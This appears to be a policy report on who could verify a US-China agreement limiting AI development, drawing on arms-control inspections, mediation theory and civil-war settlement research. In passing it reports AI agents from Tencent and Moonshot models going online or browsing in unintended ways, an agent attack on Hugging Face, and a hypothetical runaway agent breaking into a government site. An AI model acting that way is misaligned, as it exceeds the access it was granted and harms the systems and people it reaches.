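Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used a model of mediation to argue that neutrality, which most people would want in a verifier, can make a mediator less believable. A mediator often tries to prevent a war by telling one side that the other is determined to fight. A mediator that wants only peace has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, because a frightened side will make concessions. That side knows this, so it ignores the warning.

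In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was telling the truth, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to say the same if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, that the threat of a NATO ground attack was serious, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the warning because Russia sided with Serbia and would have advised him to hold out if it had thought NATO was bluffing. He acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion was unimportant.

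A verifier has a different job. It mainly has to say whether a party will keep its promises, and Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, finds that this requires a different kind of messenger. Suppose a mediator thinks that A will honour a deal with probability q, and that B will go ahead if the mediator vouches for A. Cooperation is worth ρ to the mediator, no deal is worth zero, and a deal in which A exploits B is worth β. In this simplified version of Kydd's model, the mediator will vouch for A if

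qρ + (1 − q)β > 0.

A mediator that cares only about getting a deal has a β of zero. It will vouch for A even if q is 1%, so B learns nothing from its assurance. If ρ is 1 and β is −3, the mediator considers a betrayal three times as bad as a successful deal is good. It will then vouch for A only if q is above 75%, so B can take its assurance seriously. Kydd concludes that a credible trust-builder must prefer no deal to seeing either side exploited. If the mediator will deal with the parties again, concern for its reputation can make up for only a small bias.

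These models describe mediators, so applying them to AI inspectors is an inference. They suggest that a verifier would have a reason to overlook violations if its budget and standing depended on the agreement's survival. A better candidate would be a country that would suffer if either power gained a decisive lead by cheating. Many middle-sized states fit that description, though most also depend on one of the two powers for trade or defence.

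The verifier also needs information that does not come from the parties. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay argue that a mediator with no independent source of information has no effect, because a party that would lie to its opponent would also lie to the mediator. A verifier that only passed on American and Chinese declarations would have this weakness, so it would need its own instruments or inspectors.

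Domestic openness may make a neutral state more credible. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception is riskier for democratic mediators because their news media are more likely to expose it. This might not reassure Beijing, since most democracies with strong AI expertise are American allies.

Kydd's earlier argument suggests that a joint team of officials from both sides could replace a neutral judge. Each government has good reason to believe reassuring news from its own officials, because they would be quick to report a violation by the other side. Washington would be more likely to accept a report that a Chinese company had complied if it came from American members of the team than if it came from a Swiss inspector.

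### Inspection by the parties themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the INF Treaty. The Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to train American inspectors and escort Soviet ones around American sites. Inspectors could visit the places listed in the treaty and watch the gates of one missile plant in each country.

Inspectors for the INF Treaty missed some missiles outside the listed sites. In March 1990, East Germany announced that it had 24 Soviet SS-23s, a type that the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before signing the treaty, and the United States accused it of bad faith. The treaty stayed in force, and the countries that held the missiles destroyed them over the next twelve years. AI inspections could have the same gap, because a country could place chips in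 a friendly state that hadn't signed the agreement.

New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they had chosen. The United States and Russia dealt with disputes in a commission of their own officials, which decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this system broke down. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to reschedule them, and the commission did not meet after October 2021. In January 2023, the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

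Russia acted openly, so a neutral judge would have added little evidence. But the episode shows how much a two-party system depends on both parties taking part. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues mention defining a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An inspector who was denied access could then report a violation without having to prove what was inside.

Argentina and Brazil share an inspection agency. Both had run secretive nuclear programmes under military rule. In the late 1980s their new civilian presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

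In 2004, Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying that it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay behind panels, but that inspectors could examine the pipes around them and measure the uranium going in and out. Inspectors have not reported any diversion of material for weapons. The arrangement shows that a verifier can sometimes check compliance without seeing how a machine works. But Brazil and Argentina had no nuclear weapons and were already giving up their rivalry when they created ABACC, their joint inspection agency, whereas the United States and China are not giving up theirs in AI.

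Daley proposes a similar body for AI, a technical secretariat that both governments would run. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access when it found discrepancies. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

Much would depend on how such a body reached decisions. Suppose nine people had to judge a suspicious training run, three of them American, three Chinese and three from elsewhere. If they needed consensus, either government could block a finding against itself. If a majority of five were enough, the three outsiders would usually decide, and the two governments would fight over who appointed them. The body could instead publish each member's assessment and let governments draw their own conclusions. Daley suggests a related approach for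 testing the monitoring methods, in which a panel that both sides trusted would keep sensitive details secret but release its conclusions and their uncertainty.

### Standing agencies

The IAEA has its own inspectors and laboratories. It had 178 member states at the time of Wasil and colleagues' study. Its board has 35 seats, with 13 reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the member states. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish one.

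The agency had been inspecting the sites that Iran declared, and it learned of secret nuclear facilities there in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed them. Inspectors then took swabs and found traces of highly enriched uranium, which could have meant that Iran was making material for a bomb. After two years of analysis, the agency concluded that most of the traces had probably come from second-hand Pakistani equipment, as Iran claimed. It also established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years.

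The agency cleared Iran of one suspicion and confirmed others, neither of which Washington could have done convincingly alone. When its board voted in September 2005 that Iran had broken its obligations, Russia and China abstained. The following February, both voted to report Iran to the Security Council, which first imposed sanctions on the country in December 2006.

More than four years had passed since the exposure. Uranium enrichment is slow enough that this delay was tolerable, though damaging. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the response window has shrunk to about seven months by the time the agreement stops being worthwhile. An AI agency that worked at the IAEA's pace would report violations too late for anyone to respond.

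The rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) allow it to move faster. Wasil and colleagues note that it can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. Its hardest case was Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. The OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Its investigators later found that sarin had killed people again in 2017, but at the time they had no mandate to say who was responsible. Member states gave the organisation that power in 2018, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights.

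Syria had also declared only part of its programme. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times the number Assad had admitted. Inspectors had long said publicly that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not establish how much was missing.

Creating a similar agency for AI would go against a long trend. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They define "independent" broadly, including treaties such as INF under which the parties inspected each other. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes a new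 agency unlikely soon, although China might accept one under the United Nations.

### Scientists who test the methods first

Before anyone agrees to a treaty, governments can also ask scientists to find out what verification could achieve. The Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976, when a complete nuclear test ban was still far off. Governments on both sides of the Cold War sent seismologists to work out how a worldwide network could detect underground explosions.

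The group ran three large trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, countries mainly exchanged summaries of what their stations had measured. By the third, stations were sending data continuously to an international centre, which became the prototype for the monitoring system in the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring network works. It detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, even though the explosion was small and many planned stations were not yet running.

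The group gave negotiators measured detection limits to argue about, but did not accuse anyone of cheating. Negotiators had lacked such limits in 1963, when Khrushchev and the Americans haggled over the number of inspections. Because of the group's work, American and Soviet experts had also tested many of the same methods together before serious negotiations began.

Daley thinks this shows that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he calls the group an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within established arms control institutions. For AI he suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what a monitoring method detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. For example, American and Chinese laboratories could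 each try to hide a training run from the same power sensor and compare the results, without having to show each other a frontier model.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the possible verifiers. The entries are judgments based on the cases above and on how an AI agreement would probably work.

| Verifier | Independence | Access | Expertise in AI | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two states inspecting each other | None | Whatever the treaty grants | High | Fast, but nobody settles disputes |
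| Joint secretariat | Shared control | Potentially high | High if both lend staff | Fast unless it needs consensus |
| Standing agency | Fairly high | Mostly declared sites | It would have to recruit | Often years |
| Regional body such as ABACC | Shared control | High between willing neighbours | Depends on the members | Moderate |
| Neutral states or scientists | High | Low without special permission | Uneven | Fast with open data |
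| Private evaluators | Depends on who pays and appoints them | Whatever the company grants | Very high | Days to months |
| Hardware that reports automatically | Depends on who built it | Narrow but continuous | Not applicable | Minutes |

Automatic hardware would not fully solve the problem of finding a neutral third party. A chip has no nationality or interests of its own, but people design it, and someone would have to decide what to do if it stopped reporting. Daley points out that a cryptographic protocol can limit what a message reveals but doesn't settle who should judge unclear evidence.

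For the United States and China, a joint secretariat with a few outside experts seems the most promising of these. It would give each government its own people on the inspection teams and would not require 178 countries to approve a budget. But either government could easily withdraw from it.

### The AI institutes

Several governments already have bodies that test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In late 2024, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers decided what the testers could see, and neither institute had a legal right to enter a laboratory.

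Beijing would have little reason to trust a CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Even if the tests were sound, a Chinese official would expect an agency in CAISI's position to reach that conclusion.

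The international network of AI institutes was founded in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Its members have run joint tests, which gives them practice in comparing methods across countries. China was not a founding member, and in 2025 Chinese institutions set up their own association for AI safety and development. Singapore may be the member best placed to act as a go-between, because it has good relations with both the United States and China and has experience in joint testing.

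### Private evaluators and the White House Accord

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a third party can achieve with access to a developer's information, since much of its evidence about the agents must have come from OpenAI. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but a company that disliked its findings could refuse to cooperate next time.

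Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would match the pledge. Embedded evaluators could notice things that a visitor would miss, such as an undisclosed training run. They would give the US government valuable information. The Chinese government's trust in them would depend on who chose them, whether the company could remove them, and whom they were allowed to tell. An American laboratory is very unlikely to embed a Chinese government inspector.

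The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also calls for companies to have an external auditor or evaluator. This is one of four layers of oversight described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The others are controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

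The auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work, which is a much narrower task than judging whether the company has kept within an international limit. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about similar companies without either making a mistake.

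Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable. If a company can choose its auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work, it may prefer the cheapest and least demanding one. In Kydd's terms, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to vouch for every company.

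The US government may also learn about frontier models directly. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), in June Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system under which the government can examine these models before release. This could give American officials firmer grounds for telling China that a model had passed certain tests, though China would still have to take their word for it.

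State laws are more binding, but they require less of developers than an international verifier would need. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports. Chinese readers can also see public documents of this kind, which are somewhat more believable than a press release because a company that lies in them risks penalties.

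### China's testing and filing system

China's government has more formal power over its developers. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their services could influence public opinion. National standards call for companies to test samples of training data and model answers. Regulators can demand information and order changes.

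Many of these tests concern political content, discrimination and privacy. If a filing shows that a chatbot refuses to criticise the Communist Party, US officials still can't tell whether the chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. The rules also mainly cover services offered to the public, so a laboratory could train a powerful model for internal use without going through the same process. And the regulator answers to the government whose compliance it would be verifying.

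American leaders give the system little credit in any case. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Trump as saying "China has no guardrails", but notes that Beijing has complex rules on how companies use AI.

The same report describes accusations against Chinese companies that nobody is in a position to judge. In October, a group of investigators with roots in California said they had detected a "fleet" of AI agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests of other companies' models, but that its review had found no deliberate targeting. American security firms have also said that models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI got online when they should not have. Beijing can dismiss such claims as attacks by competitors, and Washington can dismiss the companies' denials.

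Chinese evaluators could be more persuasive to Americans. One of them, the start-up Fangcun AI, published a report in October. If such a firm found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, American officials would have reason to believe it, because the firm would gain little at home by embarrassing a Chinese company. Chinese officials would have similar reason to believe an American evaluator that criticised OpenAI. Independent evaluators are therefore most credible abroad when they report problems with their own country's models, which they can do only if their government lets them publish.

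### Reporting at home before reporting abroad

Triolo told VOA that the incident channel depends on companies first reporting to their own governments. Any declaration of training runs would depend on this too. Companies have good reasons not to report, since doing so may bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny or bad publicity. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

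American reporting rules do not yet fit the channel well. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. If a company took the full 15 days and officials took two more to decide what to tell Beijing, the warning would arrive after 17 days, while a runaway agent could do its damage within hours.

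The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the reporting deadlines. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a Chinese government website and hurt nobody, the incident might not qualify under that provision, although Triolo expects that sort of event to trigger a warning. The reports also go to a state emergency office, not to the Treasury officials who run the dialogue with China.

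Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 set stricter deadlines, requiring network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules could cover an AI agent's attack on a Chinese network. It is less clear that they would require a Chinese laboratory to report an attack by its own agent on someone abroad.

Nuclear safeguards also rely on domestic records. Countries under full IAEA safeguards must keep a national account of their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that account against what they find. The United States briefly had the beginnings of an equivalent for AI. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

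## How far sovereignty limits comparison with other conflicts

No outside verifier could force the United States or China to comply with a limit on AI. Research on civil wars suggests this could be a serious weakness, because warring parties have rarely completed a settlement unless an outside power protected them while they disarmed. How far that finding applies to AI depends on what two sovereign states can do for themselves that a disarmed rebel movement cannot.

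### Why civil-war settlements fail

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Barbara Walter (1997) examined why in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*. Of the 41 civil wars she studied, 17 had serious negotiations, and in 16 of those the parties drafted at least a ceasefire. Nine of the 17 nevertheless continued until one side won. These findings count against the usual explanation that enemies in a civil war cannot agree on terms.

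In *Committing to Peace*, Walter (2002) extends the data to 1992 and finds the same pattern. About 62% of negotiations led to a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of them.

Her explanation is that a civil-war settlement requires two armies to become one. At some point each side has to give up its troops and the territory it holds. After that it can neither enforce the rest of the agreement nor survive a surprise attack. Disarming in small, matching steps only postpones this moment. A group that fears a massacre may find even a 5% risk unacceptable. This is a commitment problem like those Powell describes, except that here complying with the settlement itself makes each side vulnerable.

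A guarantor, an outside power that promises to protect the parties or punish violations, can get them through this period. Walter thinks the promise is believable only if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping it, enough force to punish either side, and some way to show resolve.

Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement had an outside guarantor. The rebels signed after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until the new government was in place. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, later called the troops "really vital" because they stopped Rhodesian forces from attacking the camps where his fighters assembled. Both sides also kept a way to escape. Many camps were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, and white Rhodesians could keep British citizenship.

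### The effect of a guarantee

Walter counts a promise of protection as a guarantee even if the guarantor sends no troops. She counts a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

| | Lasting settlement | One side won |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks but no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No talks and no guarantee | 0 | 24 |

The correlation between a guarantee and a lasting settlement is 0.84 across all 41 wars and 0.78 among the 17 with talks. Among those 17, a military stalemate was the only other factor with a significant effect, at 0.49. Long and bloody wars were more likely to reach negotiations, but once talks had begun, how long or bloody the war had been made no difference to the outcome. Ripeness may therefore be a better explanation of why enemies start talking than of why they disarm.

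The two settlements without a guarantee were Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970. Walter points out that neither required the rivals to dissolve standing armies of their own, because armed peasants or hired tribes had done most of the fighting. She takes this as support for her explanation.

Political arrangements could replace some outside force. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie promised the southern rebels safety but sent no soldiers. The treaty gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement provided for little more than a shared cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed it.

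These results are unlikely to be due to luck. If six guarantees were assigned at random among the 17 wars with talks, all six would go to the wars that ended in settlements only about once in 440 tries. But the numbers are small, and some classifications are debatable. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, while most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's settlement held for eleven years before the war resumed.

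### Do guarantors choose the easy cases?

Outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where peace is already likely, in which case guarantees would correlate with success without causing it. One of Walter's two tests of this is a separate analysis of the 17 wars with talks, where the correlation remains strong. This weakens the objection only slightly, since a cautious guarantor could still pick the most promising of the 17.

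She also examines individual negotiations to see whether parties that had settled their other disputes still needed a guarantor. In December 1985, Uganda's government and rebels agreed to share power and form a joint army. They asked four countries for a peacekeeping force, but Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the agreement. In Chad in 1979, the rivals formed a unity government, but an African peacekeeping force did not arrive on schedule, and the government collapsed within months. In both cases, the parties still feared for their security after agreeing on terms. However, Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the Ugandan deal to fail.

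Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, studies the same problem using different cases. She examines where peacekeepers go after civil wars, then controls for conditions that might affect both their deployment and the chance of peace, and still finds that peacekeeping makes peace more stable. Her later book, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), finds that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep. If that is right, a simple comparison of wars with and without peacekeepers would understate how much they help.

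That book also reports that small missions with the parties' consent often do as well as larger ones with authority to use force. This finding matters for AI, where any third party would have to work by consent. It conflicts with Walter's 1997 article, which argues that observers without military backing have little effect. Her 2002 book is less strict and credits third parties that "enforce or verify" the transition.

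### Three civil wars with little outside force

El Salvador is a good example of supervision without a guarantor. Under the January 1992 peace accords, the FMLN rebels demobilised in five stages, each linked to government steps such as reducing the army and transferring land. A few hundred UN military observers watched both sides. When the government fell behind, the rebels delayed their next stage, and the UN negotiated a new timetable. Each side could answer a violation only while it still had something to withhold, which is why Walter expects such arrangements to fail near the end.

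El Salvador's peace agreement nearly collapsed in May 1993, five months after the FMLN guerrillas had formally finished demobilising, when an explosion in Nicaragua's capital exposed a hidden store of their weapons. The FMLN admitted that it had more, and UN observers supervised their destruction. The war did not resume. The observers had missed a serious violation, but they gave the FMLN a way to correct it that the government could accept. Outside pressure also helped, because the Salvadoran army depended heavily on American aid, but no country has comparable influence over the United States or China.

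Angola shows how observers can fail. The UN sent several hundred observers to supervise the 1991 peace agreement, but both armies were still largely intact when the country voted in September 1992. The rebel movement UNITA rejected its defeat and went back to war. Walter notes that in later talks UNITA refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place.

In Northern Ireland, the third party had no soldiers. An independent commission under the Canadian general John de Chastelain, set up in 1997, oversaw the destruction of paramilitary weapons, but it could not search for arms or punish anyone who kept them. Before the Irish Republican Army (IRA) agreed to destroy its weapons, it let two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its hidden stores. The two men returned to check that nobody had touched the weapons,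 and they did not reveal where the stores were. Inspectors could check a sealed hall of AI chips in much the same way.

Secrecy made the commission's findings hard for unionists to accept. In October 2003, de Chastelain reported that the IRA had destroyed a large quantity of arms, but had promised not to say what they were. The unionist leader David Trimble suspended a planned political deal the same day. When the commission announced in 2005 that the IRA had disposed of all its weapons, a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister confirmed they had watched the disposal. The two communities restored their shared government in 2007.

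Unlike the rebels in Walter's theory, the IRA could disarm without risking its members' lives, because the British state remained armed but had no plan to massacre the IRA's supporters. Disarming was politically painful, but verification was probably enough because being cheated would have done limited harm. The process still took eight years, which would be far too slow for a dispute over a training run.

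### What keeps ceasefires between states

Wars between states resemble the American-Chinese case more closely because both sides keep their governments and armies. *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), also by Fortna, examines why some ceasefires between states last longer than others. She uses hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a ceasefire will break down at a given moment if it has held until then. She can therefore learn from ceasefires that are still holding as well as from those that failed.

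Fortna finds that stronger agreements last longer. Four measures in particular affect how long peace holds:

- demilitarized zones
- explicit guarantees from third parties
- peacekeeping
- joint commissions that settle disputes

She argues that measures such as demilitarized zones, joint commissions and outside guarantees make an attack less attractive, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions and stop accidents from escalating. An outside guarantee can therefore help states too, but it is one useful measure among several, and the belligerents can create a demilitarized zone or a joint commission themselves.

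Sceptics reply that states sign strong agreements when they expect peace to last anyway, so the agreements don't themselves prolong it. Fortna still finds that strong agreements prolong peace after controlling for how decisively the war ended, how destructive it was and how the two sides compared in strength. Her controls cannot capture everything the governments privately knew, such as how badly each wanted another war.

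The Korean armistice of 1953 is especially relevant because it ended the only war in which American and Chinese armies have fought each other on a large scale. It created a demilitarized zone and a joint military commission, and it banned both sides from bringing in additional weapons. Inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to check compliance with the ban at ports and airfields. The American-led command accused the North of evading the inspections and expelled the inspectors from the South in 1956. In 1957 it announced that it would no longer observe the weapons limit, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

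The ceasefire has survived for more than seventy years without the arms limit, largely because each side can still defend itself. This is encouraging for peace between sovereign rivals, but much less so for a limit on AI. Fortna measures whether war resumes, not whether states keep to limits on weapons. An AI agreement could collapse completely, and the race start again, while the United States and China remained at peace.

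### Four points of comparison

Four differences affect how much the civil-war findings apply to the United States and China. The entries for AI are inferences.

| | Rivals in a civil war | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Must they merge into one state? | Usually | No |
| Do they keep their own means of response? | Not once they have disarmed | Yes, unless the agreement takes them away |
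| Can an outsider punish them? | Often | Not by force |
| Do inspectors need their consent? | Usually, but outsiders can press for it | Yes, and either can withdraw it |

An AI agreement would not require the United States and China to merge their armies or trust each other's police. Walter considers the merging of armies the main difference between civil wars and wars between states. Rival states can strengthen their borders, find allies, build early-warning systems or withhold trade. If one of them breaks a deal, the other may be no worse off than before it signed.

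Each country would keep its engineers, factories and armed forces, but whether it kept its AI capacity would depend on the agreement. If a government's chips sat sealed and idle on its own territory, it could restart them if the other side cheated. If inspectors had destroyed the chips, the government would be closer to the position of a disarmed rebel group. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals for AI agreements they compared include kill-switches, which disable chips remotely. If a rival or a joint body controlled the switch, a government could lose its means of response when it needed them.

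Walter found that demands to disarm often increased fear, and that rivals were more likely to keep their promises if each could retain weapons the other could see. Her evidence favours letting each side keep some capability. Idle chips are a risk, however, because a cheating government could restart them too. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks during a pause as both countries add computing power.

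The guarantors Walter describes were stronger than the parties they protected, or could at least punish whichever side broke the deal. No country is in that position with the United States and China. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, even one about its own conduct.

The United States and China have each rejected an international ruling without being forced to comply. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. In 2016, an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case and declared the ruling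 void. Neither case involved a verification agreement, and a government might care more about a finding under a treaty it had negotiated. But neither country would have to fear that a verifier could enforce its findings.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on inspectors at AI facilities, and six also call for inspections at short notice. Their paper assesses whether such methods are technically feasible but does not address sovereignty. Even the paper's last resort, switching off all the chips in a monitored building, would be possible only if the host government's guards let a foreign inspector do it.

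A country can also withdraw its consent in the middle of a crisis. In May 1967, Egypt told the UN to remove the peacekeepers who had separated it from Israel for a decade. Israel had never accepted them on its side of the border, so the force had to leave, and war broke out less than three weeks later. Egypt's demand did clearly warn Israel that the situation had changed. A government that ordered AI inspectors out would also alert its rival, but the warning would come too late if a secret breakout had already succeeded.

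Two states can choose their own observers even if a veto stops the Security Council from providing them. After Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, Soviet opposition kept the UN from supplying a force to monitor the Sinai. The two countries and the United States created a separate organisation, which has worked there since 1982. Its observers report violations to both governments but cannot compel either to comply. However, both governments depended on American aid, which gave the United States influence over them that no outside party has over both the United States and China.

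A lasting AI agreement would depend less on outside force than a civil-war settlement does. Because the United States and China are sovereign, no one can compel them to comply, but each can respond to a violation on its own. If one broke a training limit, the other would mainly need to find out in time to resume its own development. Reliable information could therefore provide much of the protection that a guarantor's soldiers provide in a civil war.

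### If a lead became decisive

This reasoning fails if one side could gain a decisive lead before the other had time to respond. Patell and Guest discuss a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. A small lead in AI might grow into such an advantage if better AI systems helped to build still better ones. Resuming development would then come too late for the state that had fallen behind.

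Its position would then be like that of a rebel army that had handed over its weapons. Walter describes a threshold beyond which a group can no longer defend itself. Once both sides know that this threshold exists, each can expect the other to wait until that point and then strike. In a civil war, a guarantor can protect the weaker side. The United States and China would have no such guarantor, and China could not expect a coalition of smaller states to protect it from an American government with overwhelming power.

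Unlike a rebel group, which keeps its guns if it refuses to sign a treaty, a country that refuses to sign an AI agreement may still lose the race, so it has to weigh that risk against the risk that its rival will cheat. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing thought an open race had a 30% chance of giving the United States a decisive lead, while a monitored pause left a 10% chance of a successful secret breakout. The pause would make China safer even without a guarantor. If Washington put its own risks at 10% in a race and 15% under a pause, it would refuse. The country that is ahead may therefore demand more protection than the one that is behind.

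The sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as a deterrent would preserve a form of self-help in this situation, if a government could tell when to use it.

### Why such a lead may not come

Rendall and colleagues describe how very advanced AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, either by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

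A simple calculation shows how difficult a disarming strike would be. Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads, about as many as outside estimates gave China in 2025, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, six would get through, and the chance of stopping all 600 would be only about 0.2%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each one.

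This calculation assumes that the warheads fail independently. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many at once, which would make the attacker's task much easier. But the attacker would still have to trust a method that nobody had tested in a nuclear war. Patell and Guest argue that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could bear, and they consider it far from clear that this is possible.

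The time needed to build things also limits what a lead in AI can achieve. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If all progress became ten times as fast, a lead of seven months would equal almost six years of progress at the present rate. But sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. An AI system might design a new missile defence in a week, but companies would still need years to build enough interceptors.

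The early nuclear age offers some support for this view. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about fifty of them in mid-1948 and could not use them to force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Soviet spies also shortened the monopoly by stealing American designs, and some analysts expect espionage to make an AI lead temporary in the same way.

A decisive lead is still possible, since an AI system that could improve itself might advance in unprecedented ways. A country could keep its missiles and still lose most of its influence if a rival's economy grew many times larger. That would be a severe loss, but the weaker country's population would be in much less physical danger than a disarmed group in a civil war. The civil-war comparison therefore probably overstates how exposed the loser would be when both countries are nuclear powers.

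But leaders may act on the fear of a decisive lead even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest think the idea of such a lead could worry security officials more as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether one is possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that states could become quick to attack in a crisis because they feared a first strike. Walter finds that groups in civil wars respond to how safe they feel as much as to how safe they are. A government that believed in a decisive lead might reject adequate verification, and no guarantor could reassure it.

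### Companies hold what inspectors need to see

Agreements between states usually assume that each government controls the weapons it promises to limit, but private companies own most of the chips, code and models used in AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's researchers had traced only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips to identified facilities. The researchers looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies may know more. But a reliable register of chips would still depend on companies' records.

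A rival may not distinguish between these companies and their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as part of American state power. The Pentagon has since reinforced such beliefs by awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of these companies secretly broke a limit, Beijing would probably blame Washington, even if no official had known.

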